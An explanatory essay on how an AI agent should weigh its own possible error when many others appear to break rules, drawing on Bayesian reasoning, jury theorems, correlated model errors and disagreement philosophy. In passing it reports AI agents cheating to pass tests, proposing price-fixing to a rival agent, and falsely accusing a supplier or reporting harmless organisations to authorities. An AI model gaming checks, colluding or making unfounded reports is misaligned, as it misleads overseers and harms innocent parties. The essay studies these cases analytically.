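# When Everyone Else Seems to Be Breaking the Rules, Should an AI Suspect Itself?

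## What widespread apparent rule-breaking can mean

In a well-known joke, Beth phones her friend James to warn him that the radio has reported some nut driving the wrong way on the motorway. "There are hundreds of them," James replies. The version in Language Museum's *Wrong Direction* comes from the philosopher Noël Carroll's *Humour: A Very Short Introduction*. James sees the other cars clearly, and he knows that traffic on one side of a motorway runs in one direction. His only mistake is about which side he is on, but it makes him wrong about every driver he meets.

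An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts in the world can end up in James's situation. It may see drivers, suppliers or other AI systems do things that, based on everything it has learned, they should not do. An apparent violation is conduct that the system classifies as breaking a rule, whether or not anybody has broken one. When one driver in a thousand appears to break a rule, that driver usually is breaking it. When nearly all of them appear to, the system has to consider own error, the possibility that it is wrong about the rule, the facts or its own position. But crowds do break rules, and occasionally only the odd one out knows what the rule is.

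Real drivers make James's mistake too. In March 2023 a man on Highway 77 in Nebraska called 911 to report a driver on the wrong side of the road. CBS News' *Suspected drunk driver accidentally calls cops on himself* reports that police found the caller was the one on the wrong side, with more than twice the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. He told the officer he "must have missed an exit". When the dispatcher asked him to describe the other vehicle, according to the television station WSVN, he complained that its driver "had his brights on". According to the road safety institute SWOV, radio stations in the Netherlands interrupt their programmes when someone reports a wrong-way driver and advise motorists to flash their headlights at the car as a warning. The oncoming driver in Nebraska may have been trying to give the same warning, which the caller, certain he was on the correct side,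 would have seen as another offence.

Video in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane amid World Cup traffic* (2026) shows a driverless Waymo taxi to the left of a double yellow line, facing oncoming traffic. It then cut off another car to return to its lane. The footage doesn't show whether the software misidentified the lane or correctly detected the line and crossed it anyway.

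### What goes into an apparent violation

To judge that someone is breaking a rule, an observer needs an observation of what they did, a rule it believes applies, and a belief about its own situation, such as where it is, what time it is or what job it has. James is right about what the other drivers did and about the rule, but wrong about his own situation. Correcting that one belief would eliminate the hundreds of apparent violations without any change in the other drivers' behaviour.

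An AI system gets the same inputs from several places. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, so it can write, answer questions and choose among actions. An AI agent, here, is a program that lets such a model act by itself to complete a task. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest design as a loop in which the model calls a tool (to send an email or check a bank balance, for example), receives the result, and calls another. The paper uses this design to have language models run a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time.

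Such an agent gets some of its information from training, which stops at a date called the training cutoff. Laws, prices and office-holders may have changed since then. It gets more from its context, the text the model receives at each step. In most Vending-Bench runs, the context held only the latest 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the agent's history. To make up for the lost history, the agents had stored memory, which consisted of notes and databases outside the context that they could write to and search. Stored memory helps only if the agent consults it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model in the test, wrote itself a long summary every day but never retrieved one.

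The agent's world model is everything it takes to be true about its surroundings, the rules and itself, and uses to predict and act. It can include a rule from training, an inventory count from yesterday and a note from last month, with nothing to mark which of them are out of date.

### The possible explanations

Suppose that James really does see hundreds of cars coming towards him. Several quite different states of the motorway would produce that view.

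| Explanation | What has happened on the motorway |
|---|---|
| Separate violations | Each oncoming driver has chosen to go the wrong way, for reasons of his or her own |
| Shared cause | A misplaced sign has sent them all up the wrong carriageway |
| Own error: wrong rule | The police have reversed the carriageway for the evening, and the others are obeying them |
| Own error: wrong data or memory | The headlights belong to cars on the far carriageway, and James has misjudged the distance in the rain |
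| Own error: wrong place or time | James missed an exit and is on the wrong side himself |

James may be unable to tell the misplaced sign from the police reversal, because in both cases one event makes everybody else do the same thing at the same time. But the others are breaking the rule when the sign is misplaced, while James is the one breaking it after the police reversal.

AI systems have supplied examples for every row, including a cartel as an example of separate violations. *Vending-Bench* had one agent per simulation, but later simulations had several agents compete. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reproduces an email from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to a competitor running on Gemini 3 Pro. The sender proposed that they align prices, at $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, "to keep margins healthy for everyone".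 An agent that classified this as collusion would be right. The violations are separate because each operator has its own profit to protect, but they soon become less clearly separate, since an invitation like this, once circulated, is something the colluders have in common.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a purer case of a shared cause. AI agents were given a programming task in which one of the tests contradicted the specification. Their instructions said that the work would be accepted when all tests passed, and also that it should follow the specification, without saying which took priority. Two Claude models followed the specification. The other five cheated to pass the tests, in 88% of their runs overall. When the researchers added one sentence stating which took priority, no model cheated in 280 further runs. Someone watching the original runs would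 have been right that most of the models were breaking the rule, but blaming each model separately would have missed the ambiguous instruction that caused the cheating.

Almost all agents can also break a rule that is clear. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients in simulated worlds, where some steps need permission. In seven of the hard worlds, agents achieved every required outcome in 52 runs, but none of those runs earned a strict pass, because each world contains one permission that almost all agents miss. Ignorance of the rules is only a partial excuse, since agents opened the guidance on consent in 76% of runs across the benchmark. An agent that stopped to ask for permission in one of those seven worlds would be right to do so, even though almost no other agent did.

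The first entry under "own error" in the table is the wrong rule. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes a rolling road block, in which a California patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass. One Waymo taxi tried to pass anyway. The officers had temporarily replaced the usual rules, as they have the power to do, so the patrol car was driving badly only if judged by the lane markings and posted speed limit. The human drivers behind a patrol car generally work out that the rules have changed, even if they have never seen the manoeuvre before.

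An AI's data can be wrong simply because it looked too early. In one Vending-Bench run, Claude 3.5 Haiku paid a supplier, checked its inventory once before the goods arrived, and decided that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50. A self-driving car can also lose data partway through a situation. One of the recalls in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) followed a collision in which a taxi obeyed an officer directing traffic and then lost sight of the officer behind an obstruction. A car in that position could easily mistake drivers who are still following the officer's hand signals for drivers running a red light.

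The strangest example is of an agent that was wrong about its place or time. A Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent failed to stock its vending machine because it thought its orders had arrived when they were still on the way. It also believed that ten days without sales meant failure, when the actual condition was ten consecutive days of failing to pay the daily fee, so it declared the business closed. Backlund and Petersson report that when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, the agent addressed an email to the FBI about an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The fee was legitimate and the business was still open, but the agent believed it was in a time after a closure that had never happened. Models that reject the current date because their training ended earlier make a simpler mistake of this type. The vending agent was wrong about its situation because it had also misunderstood a rule and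 misread the delivery schedule, and real cases will often be mixed in this way.

These vending machine agents ran on models that are now well out of date. Their mistakes are still useful because the logs record each step from a false belief to an accusation.

### Weighing one explanation against another

The standard tool for choosing between explanations is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that describes how evidence should change a belief. It needs two ingredients. The prior is how probable an explanation was before the evidence came in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true. For two competing explanations A and B, the rule takes its simplest form in odds:

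odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The Haiku agent's dispute with its supplier shows how it works, using invented numbers. If there is one dishonest supplier for every 50 honest ones, the prior odds of fraud are 1 to 50. On the morning of the delivery date, the agent checks its inventory and finds nothing. The inventory would certainly be empty if the supplier were a fraudster, but deliveries in this simulation can come later in the day, so it would almost certainly be empty at that hour with an honest supplier too. The likelihood ratio is therefore about one, and the odds of fraud stay at roughly 1 to 50.

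Suppose the agent checks again in the evening, by which time 95 of every 100 honest deliveries have arrived. If the inventory is still empty, that is 20 times as likely under fraud as under honesty (1 ÷ 0.05), and the odds of fraud rise to 20 to 50, or 2 to 5. Honesty is still more likely, though an enquiry would be reasonable. Instead of checking again, the agent sent more emails demanding money, which gave it no new evidence of fraud.

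For James, A could be that he is on the wrong side of the road and B that the other drivers are. He would see oncoming headlights in either case. How much it matters that there are hundreds of cars depends on whether a single cause could have put them all there, which needs a separate calculation.

How far to trust the probabilities an agent reports depends on its calibration, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. When a calibrated agent reports violations with 90% confidence, about nine in ten of those reports are correct, and a user can plan for the rest being false accusations. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, asks for uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this puts the model at odds with official scientific or government bodies. It also asks the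 model to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. By that standard, whether an agent is alone in its view or agrees with an authority doesn't settle how confident it should be.

### Two opposite dangers

An agent that never suspects itself will accuse innocent people or put them in danger. Anthropic has used Petri, a tool in which one AI system tests another in simulated situations, to give models routine work at fictional organisations whose files contain evidence of misconduct. Models sometimes tried to report the organisation even when the files clearly showed that the supposed misconduct was harmless. In one scenario a company released clean water into the sea, and in another a sweet-maker used sugar. Anthropic considers autonomous reporting generally inappropriate for current systems, partly because they often have limited or skewed information and often misunderstand it.

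False reports do more harm when other machines act on them. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system whose instructions make reporting norm violations "every agent's responsibility" and warn that a report may get its target banned. A separate model judges whether a violation took place, using the list of norms and the accused agent's recent actions, and its instructions forbid assumptions about the wider context. Such a judge could catch a reporter that had misread an action, but it would repeat the reporter's mistake if the list of norms were out of date.

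Claims Journal reports that Waymo's self-driving cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, though the company knew of no resulting collisions or injuries. A car that is alone in its lane while the next lane is full has some evidence that it, rather than the other drivers, is making a mistake, if its software can recognize it as such.

An agent that always suspects itself has the reverse problem, because any crowd can lead it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 openly downloadable models questions with a single correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong one. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the crowd's in 13.3% of trials, and in 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. Those rates are modest, but it is more troubling that they changed with group labels that carried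 no information about who was likely to be right. When the researchers told a model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and did not ask for reasoning, it followed a wrong Blue majority in 16.4% of trials and a wrong Green majority in 4.2%.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, which found that models revise their answers more readily when the majority is larger, when they are less confident themselves, and when the others seem more confident. Some of this is sensible, since a large group of independent observers often knows better than one hesitant observer. But it is easy to sound confident, and a majority of AI agents may also be easy to create, because one operator can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. The sender of the price-fixing email appealed to a small group in the same way, mentioning that "a few of us" were already talking about aligning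 prices before it asked its competitor to do so.

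## What the number of apparent violators shows

Suppose a self-driving car is in James's place, and every vehicle it meets on the motorway appears to be on the wrong side. The car considers three explanations: it is mistaken about which side it is on, the other vehicles are on the wrong side because of a shared cause (the misplaced sign), or each driver is breaking the rules separately. The numbers below, and the results calculated from them, are illustrative.

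| Explanation | Prior | Chance that each vehicle looks like a violator |
|---|---|---|
| Own error | 0.001 | 0.95 |
| Shared cause | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Separate violations | 0.989 | 0.05 |

Separate violations start with almost all of the probability because they describe an ordinary day, when one driver in twenty breaks the rule, independently of the others. One in twenty is far too many for wrong-way driving, but a lower figure would only make the result more extreme. Under own error, the chance is slightly below certainty because the car might meet another vehicle that has made the same mistake. Under a shared cause, it is a little lower still because some drivers will notice that the sign is wrong.

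To update, the car multiplies each prior by the matching chance once for every vehicle it meets. After three vehicles:

own error: 0.001 × 0.95³ = 0.000857

shared cause: 0.01 × 0.90³ = 0.00729

separate violations: 0.989 × 0.05³ = 0.000124

Dividing each figure by their total, 0.00827, gives probabilities that add up to one. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Apparent violators so far | Own error | Shared cause | Separate violations |
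|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 15.2% | 83.2% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 70.6% | 21.5% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 88.1% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 14.7% | 85.3% | almost nothing |

One wrong-way vehicle probably just has a bad driver. By the third, it is very unlikely that unconnected drivers are all offending, because each new vehicle makes that explanation 18 times less likely relative to a shared cause (0.90 ÷ 0.05). But each vehicle makes the observer's own error only 1.06 times more likely relative to a shared cause (0.95 ÷ 0.90). A shared cause and the observer's own error both predict that everybody will do the same thing, so seeing more vehicles barely helps to tell them apart.

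Even the small gain depends on two assumptions. The first is a guess that the right figure is 0.95 for own error and 0.90 for a shared cause. At that rate, own error would become more likely than a shared cause at the 43rd vehicle, but if the two figures were equal, counting vehicles would not help the car tell which explanation was true. The second assumption is that each vehicle is an independent test. If a single mistake about the carriageway makes all the vehicles look wrong, and a single sign misleads all the drivers, then vehicles after the first add no evidence and the probability of own error stays at about 10%.

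The probability of separate violations falls so sharply only because people usually keep the rule. If half of all drivers broke it, as they might a speed limit on an empty road, and the other illustrative numbers stayed the same, that probability would be 94% after three vehicles and still 19% after ten. An agent that overestimates how law-abiding people are will mistake ordinary bad behaviour for a conspiracy or a fault in itself.

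The physicist E. T. Jaynes described the same pattern in his textbook *Probability Theory*, using the case of a Mrs Stewart, whose scores in a telepathy experiment were far too good to be luck. They did not persuade him of telepathy, because he thought deception was more likely from the start. The more improbable the scores were as luck, the more they pointed to deception. When evidence rules out one explanation, its probability shifts to the remaining explanations roughly in proportion to their priors. In the car's case, a shared cause was initially ten times as probable as the car's own error, so it gained most of the probability that separate violations lost.

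In *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements* (English translation, 2019), Poisson thought a witness who sees something contrary to the laws of nature could reasonably conclude that his senses had deceived him. A motorway full of wrong-way drivers is less extreme than a miracle, and the misplaced sign offers an ordinary explanation. Whether the car should likewise doubt itself depends on whether that explanation is more likely than the car being lost.

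### Adding one observation of a different kind

Suppose a passenger's phone, with its own receiver and map, shows the car on the wrong carriageway, and this reading is 20 times more likely if the car is wrong than if the other drivers are (again an illustrative figure). After ten vehicles, the odds of own error against a shared cause were about 0.17 to 1. The phone's reading raises them to about 3.4 to 1, and the probability of own error rises from 15% to about 77%. The car would have had to meet another 56 vehicles to move the odds that far by counting, even with the favourable guesses of 0.95 and 0.90.

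The phone could also agree with the car, which would make own error less likely. If the phone would contradict the car 80% of the time under own error and 4% of the time otherwise, the ratio is 20, as before, though other figures would also give that ratio. With these figures, agreement would cut the probability of own error from 15% to about 3.5%. A check is worth making when its result could move the probability a long way in either direction.

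The check has to be up to date and independent of both the car and the other drivers. A phone that downloaded its map from the car would repeat any mistake in that map, so its agreement would be very weak evidence. A map that all the other drivers were following might be the reason they were all going the same way. An ordinary map would show that the car had missed an exit, but if the police had reversed the carriageway for the evening, it would wrongly indicate that the car was going the right way.

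The table shows how much the answer depends on the priors. The chances per vehicle are the same as before, and all the figures are illustrative.

| Prior for own error | Prior for shared cause | Own error after 3 vehicles | After 10 | After 10 and the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10% | 15% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 54% | 63% | 97% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 50% | 63% | 97% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 26% |

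The middle two rows give the same result, although the prior for own error is ten times higher in one than in the other. Once separate violations are effectively ruled out, the result depends only on how probable own error is relative to a shared cause. An agent that knows itself well can therefore still reach the wrong conclusion if it knows too little about the world. If it has never heard of misplaced signs, police diversions or cartels, it will give shared causes too small a prior and blame itself too often.

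The bottom row shows an agent that considers itself nearly infallible. After it meets ten vehicles apparently going the wrong way and an independent instrument contradicts it, it still puts the chance that it is wrong at only one in four. That estimate is correct if the agent's record justifies its prior of one in ten thousand. But if the prior only reflects habitual confidence, the agent will need far more evidence than it should before it pulls over.

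### Why outnumbering the agent is not enough

One could argue that the car should give up much sooner, because each oncoming driver has in effect voted on which side is right, and the vote is hundreds to one. This argument rests on a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it for a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. The theorem assumes that every member has the same probability, above one half, of being right, and that whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows (taking odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

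For three voters, the probability that the majority is right is 3p² − 2p³, where p is the chance that each voter is right. If p is 0.7, for example, that probability is 78.4%, and with eleven voters it is about 92%. This theorem would seem to show that James is wrong, since most drivers choose the correct side of the road much more than 70% of the time.

But the theorem requires independent errors, so the car can't use it to rule out a shared cause without first assuming that there isn't one. Drivers who never communicate can still make the same mistake if they have all read the same sign. As the encyclopedia explains, a secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but shared evidence, training or conditions will still make their errors coincide. Drivers' general reliability doesn't solve this problem, because they are reliable on average across all roads but mostly wrong on the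 few where somebody has moved the sign.

Mulligan's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* shows how Bayes' rule applies to several observers. For a given explanation, the agent multiplies the probability of the first observer's report by the probability of the second's given the first, then by that of the third's given the first two, and so on. If the second driver merely followed the first, the second factor is close to one and the extra driver adds almost no evidence.

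Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, has an example that pushes this to the limit. Millions of people judge a chicken's sex by its strut, while one person, Dawn, goes by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. When the millions judge a chicken to be male and Dawn judges it to be female, an onlooker should be evenly split. Barnett's explanation is that anyone who knew the set-up could have predicted that the millions would agree with one another, so their agreement counts as a single opinion. They need not have copied it from anyone. (The Independence principle in the philosophy of disagreement is about something else, namely how far a person may use the disputed reasoning to dismiss those who dispute it.)

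Most real cases fall between a million opinions and one. A common formula for the effective number of independent observers is

effective number = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

where k is the number of observers and ρ is the correlation between their errors, running from 0 for none to 1 for identical errors. As k grows, the result approaches a ceiling of 1 ÷ ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, no crowd of any size is worth more than two independent observers. The three-voter example shows a similar loss. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), which studies trading signals from language models, proves for a standard model of correlated voters that the majority's accuracy falls steadily from Condorcet's value to that of a single voter as ρ rises. In that model, at an illustrative p of 0.7 and ρ of 0.5, three voters are right 71.4% of the time, barely better than one voter alone.

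### Copies of a model

The correlations are high for AI agents. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. The figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% under independence.

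Those models are now mostly out of date, and people often disagree about such sentences, so the exact number shouldn't carry over to clearer rules. The trend isn't reassuring, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more among more accurate models, and also among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture.

Copies of a single model are worth even less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested teams of up to 30 copies of 13 small open models on mathematics, knowledge and science questions. Thirty copies were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent agents. When the copies voted without conferring, going from two to thirty raised accuracy on school mathematics by only 0.3 percentage points, because voting only selects the answer the model gives most often.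 Across the five tests, the two models that reasoned before answering gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from one agent to thirty, while the other eleven changed by at most one point in either direction.

An AI agent that sees thirty copies of one model break a rule has therefore seen something close to one violation repeated thirty times. Even if no common sign or instruction misled the copies, their shared trained parameters are a common cause of their behaviour. The copies may also keep behaving alike when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) reports that in the experiments of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models playing coordination games stayed similar even when the payoffs rewarded being different, whereas human players diverged.

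The discount also applies to those who agree with the agent. If every car in a fleet runs the same software and all report that a carriageway is full of offenders, their reports together provide little more evidence than one car's report.

Counting sources rather than agents helps if an agent can identify the sources. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a language model write up to 32 reports on the same evidence, then combined them as though they were independent. The resulting uncertainty ranges contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32. The ranges became reliable again when the reports came from 16 separate bodies of evidence. Bara also proves that an agent cannot, in general, tell from the reports alone whether they share a source, because copying and independent discovery can produce identical reports. Sorting the reports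 by apparent similarity didn't solve the problem, because the method responded strongly to wording and hardly at all to whether the reports had a common origin.

Agreement within a group can count more than once. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated that three agreeing reports from one source are worth 3 independent reports when the correlation between them is 0, 1.70 when it is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6, and 1 when it is 1. They then told several recent models to count each source once. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse when the reports were independent. Their answers worsened by almost exactly the amount the rule itself would cause, which implies that both models had been weighing the evidence nearly correctly before the instruction. However, the prompts included the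 degree of dependence, which an agent on a road or in a market has to estimate.

### When agreement is too good

When every case points the same way, an observer should sometimes be less confident. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) modelled this for police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. A witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But a small fraction of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and in those a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. If one in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%. As the number of unanimous witnesses grows, bias becomes a better explanation for their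 agreement than guilt.

The car's beliefs can bias its judgment of other vehicles. If it mistakenly believes it is on the other carriageway, it will conclude that all the vehicles around it are breaking the rules, whether or not they are.

Even honest, accurate advisers will often disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, will have at least two on each side of a question in about 61% of cases. If a panel splits much less often than independence predicts, its members may have a hidden connection, or the questions may have been easy. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) suggests looking at errors instead, since correct answers tend to coincide anyway. Models that repeatedly make the same mistake on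 easy tasks are unlikely to be independent.

None of these methods shows whether a particular consensus is right, and settling that requires evidence from outside the group. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when agents all rely on the same fixed internal representation of a problem, no statistic computed from their outputs can distinguish a correct consensus from a mistaken one.

### Observations that do discriminate

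An observation is useful here if own error and a shared cause predict different things. Some candidates, with rough judgements in place of numbers:

| What the agent observes | Under own error | Under a shared cause | Under separate violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The others coordinate smoothly with one another | Expected | Likely, if the cause gives them all the same plan | Unlikely |
| The others react to the agent as the odd one out | Expected | Possible | Unlikely |
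| An instrument that neither the agent nor the others control sides with the others | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Parties beyond the reach of the suspected cause do the same thing | Expected | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Smooth coordination among apparent violators is strong evidence that they did not each decide separately to break the rules. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on proof in court, describes a similar case in which two witnesses tell the same unusual story. Witnesses lying independently would be unlikely to invent the same story, so their accounts support each other when a court weighs them together. Hundreds of drivers who had each decided to break the law would be just as unlikely to form orderly lanes and leave safe gaps.

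But smoothness does little to help the agent distinguish its own error from a shared cause. Cars that have all followed the same wrong sign can also keep in lane, and a cartel may run more smoothly than an honest market. Reactions to the agent are similarly weak evidence. Drivers misled by a sign might flash their lights at James just as readily as drivers on the correct side, since he would look wrong to both. Members of a cartel have an incentive to treat the one honest seller as the problem. A reaction is better evidence when it comes from somebody with nothing to gain from the practice.

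The last row of the table is often the easiest to use. If a misplaced sign at one junction is to blame, vehicles that joined the motorway elsewhere should be on the correct side. If they are also coming towards the car, the sign explanation requires a second misplaced sign, while the explanation that the car itself is on the wrong side requires no new assumption. For a suspected cartel, the equivalent of a vehicle from another junction is a seller in another town who has never been in contact with the others. For AI agents, it might be one from a different developer, working from different instructions.

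An agent that can communicate with the others can also ask for their reasons. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes a version of this for medical language models. When the models all agree, the system searches for the best evidence against their answer, shows it to them and lets them answer again. A consensus based on knowledge should survive, because the models can explain why the evidence doesn't apply, whereas models that share a misconception should change their answer. A driver who told James that everyone else was going that way would only have repeated what he had already seen, but one who told him that the police had reversed the carriageway at six o'clock would have given him something to check.

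## When equally reliable observers disagree with the agent

James has only seen where the oncoming drivers drive, and hasn't heard any of them say which side of the motorway is correct. They disagree with him if they know that traffic keeps to one side and mean to keep to it, because then each of them must believe that the side he is driving on is correct. A driver who knowingly speeds doesn't disagree with anybody about the limit, and neither does one who has never heard of the limit, since he has no opinion about it.

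The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) separates disagreements about what is true from disagreements about what to do, but adds that the second kind can be restated as the first, because people who differ over whether to do something differ over whether "we should do it" is true. An agent that only watches others has to be careful with this restatement, since "should" has several meanings. A seller who joins a cartel presumably thinks it should in the sense that joining will make it more money, which is no evidence about whether the law allows it.

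People who appear to break a rule probably believe they are following it if knowingly breaking it would gain them nothing and risk a good deal. Drivers who seem to be going the wrong way are a good example, because hardly anyone wants a head-on collision. Speeding and price-fixing benefit the people who do them, so they are much weaker evidence of what those people think the rule is. The programming agents that stopped cheating once their instructions stated a priority are harder to classify. They may have disagreed about what the task required, or they may have taken the easier option when nothing clearly ruled it out.

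If the conduct does express a belief, the weight that belief deserves depends on how reliable the believer is. An epistemic peer is someone about as well informed and reliable on a question as oneself. Peers needn't match in every respect, since one may have better evidence and the other more time to think. The encyclopedia distinguishes two kinds of peer. A person's likelihood peers are those he considers as likely as himself to judge the matter correctly. His conditional peers are those he thinks would be as likely as he is to be right if they turned out to disagree with him. Before setting out, James would have said that other drivers choose the correct side as reliably as he does, which makes them likelihood peers. But if asked on the road who would be at fault if he met a car coming the other way, he would have blamed the other driver, so he did not regard other drivers as conditional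 peers. Philosophers disagree about whether he is entitled to blame the other driver.

### The restaurant bill

The standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five people go out to dinner, agree on a 20% tip and split the total evenly. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other is equally confident that it is $45. They have done this for years, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is especially tired, and neither has had more wine than the other. Christensen thinks the first diner should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

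This is true even if both of them are nearly always right. Suppose that the diner is right with probability p and the friend with probability q, that their errors are independent, and that exactly one of them is right tonight. Then

probability that the diner is right = p(1 − q) ÷ [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

When p and q are equal, the probability that the diner is right is one half, whether both are 0.99 or both are 0.6. If the diner's figure is 0.99 and the friend's is 0.95, it is about 84%. High reliability makes disagreements rare, but once one happens, only a difference in reliability helps to show who is wrong.

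Adam Elga, another philosopher, defends a general version called the Equal Weight View, which says a person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as his own. More exactly, when he learns of a disagreement, he should be as confident that he is right as he would have been in advance, supposing that such a disagreement arose. "In advance" means setting aside his reasoning about the disputed question, but he can still consider the circumstances, such as who has been drinking.

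Giving a peer's opinion equal weight doesn't always mean averaging it with one's own. In *Disagreement as Evidence*, Christensen describes a doctor who is 97% confident in a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently reaches 96%. Averaging would make the doctor less confident, even though the second opinion supports the dosage.

In Elga's main argument, two equally good judges watch a long series of close horse races and write down the winners without being told the results. Suppose that whenever they disagreed, the first judge could reasonably be 70% confident of being right. After a hundred disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and could conclude that she was the better judge. But she would only have compared the other judge's answers with her own, which can't show who is better.

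A self-driving car could make this mistake if it logged every oncoming vehicle as a wrong-way driver and counted each entry as a correct detection. Its record would look perfect, but every entry would assume that the car itself was on the correct side. The log would be evidence of the car's reliability only if something other than the car's own judgement had confirmed the entries.

Christensen's example of two weather forecasters suggests that the car can't dismiss the disagreement just because its own reasoning, which a bystander can't see, looks sound to it. The forecasters have the same data and equally good records. Asked in advance who would more likely be wrong if one put the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%, each would say they were equally likely to be wrong. Each also knows in advance that he would find his own reasoning convincing in that case, so when he does, he learns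 nothing new about who made the mistake.

### What the agent may not hold against the others

A person who wants to give dissenters their proper weight has to assess them without assuming that they are wrong. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, calls this requirement Independence. When someone evaluates the credentials of another person's stated belief about a claim P to decide how, or whether, to modify his own, Independence requires an assessment that "doesn't rely on the reasoning behind my initial belief about P".

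For James, P is the claim that he is on the correct side. He breaks the rule if he argues, "These people are violators, so their conduct is no evidence against me," because he relied on P to class them as violators. If he used his map to arrive at P, he also breaks the rule by arguing, "My map shows that traffic here goes north, so they must be wrong." Christensen makes the same point about the bill. The diner can't dismiss the friend's $45 on the grounds that the shares came to $42.87 before rounding, because that figure is a step in the disputed calculation. If the friend accepted the $42.87 and still insisted on $45, the diner could use the $42.87, since they would disagree only about the rounding.

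Independence still allows James to take into account that he has been driving for ten hours, or that his satnav has misled him before. He may also use anything he knows about the other drivers that doesn't depend on who is right. If the police had warned of street racers who drive against the traffic for fun, he could count that against the other drivers.

The principle doesn't say how far to revise a belief, and one obvious way to complete it leads to absurdity. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who announces that nearly everyone is deluded, except for the few who wear foil hats. The man disputes so much that his listener has almost no independent reason left to think herself more reliable than he is. If people had to give way whenever they lacked such reasons, she would have to give way to him. Christensen therefore prefers a principle that requires revision only to the extent that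 there is good independent reason to think the other person equally well informed and equally likely to have reasoned correctly.

This deals with the foil hat, but it could also protect an agent whose whole world model is wrong. The more things such an agent and others disagree about, the less common ground it has for judging them reliable, and the less reason it has to change its mind. An agent that was wrong about the date, the country and the law could have less reason to defer than one that was wrong only about the date.

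### Whether the original evidence still counts

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the Equal Weight View discards the evidence that the dispute was about. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, which makes a claim 20% likely. One reads it correctly and arrives at 20%, while the other misreads it and arrives at 80%. Under the Equal Weight View, both should move to 50%, and the same would be true if the evidence had supported 80%. In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but both peers misread it, reach 70% and 90%, and settle on 80% after comparing notes. Kelly finds it implausible that averaging two mistaken estimates could make their confidence reasonable.

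According to his alternative, the Total Evidence View, what someone should believe depends on two kinds of evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on the question, as when a road sign shows the direction of traffic. Higher-order evidence is about how reliable one's own reasoning is, and includes being tired or learning that one's peers reached a different answer. Which kind counts for more varies from case to case.

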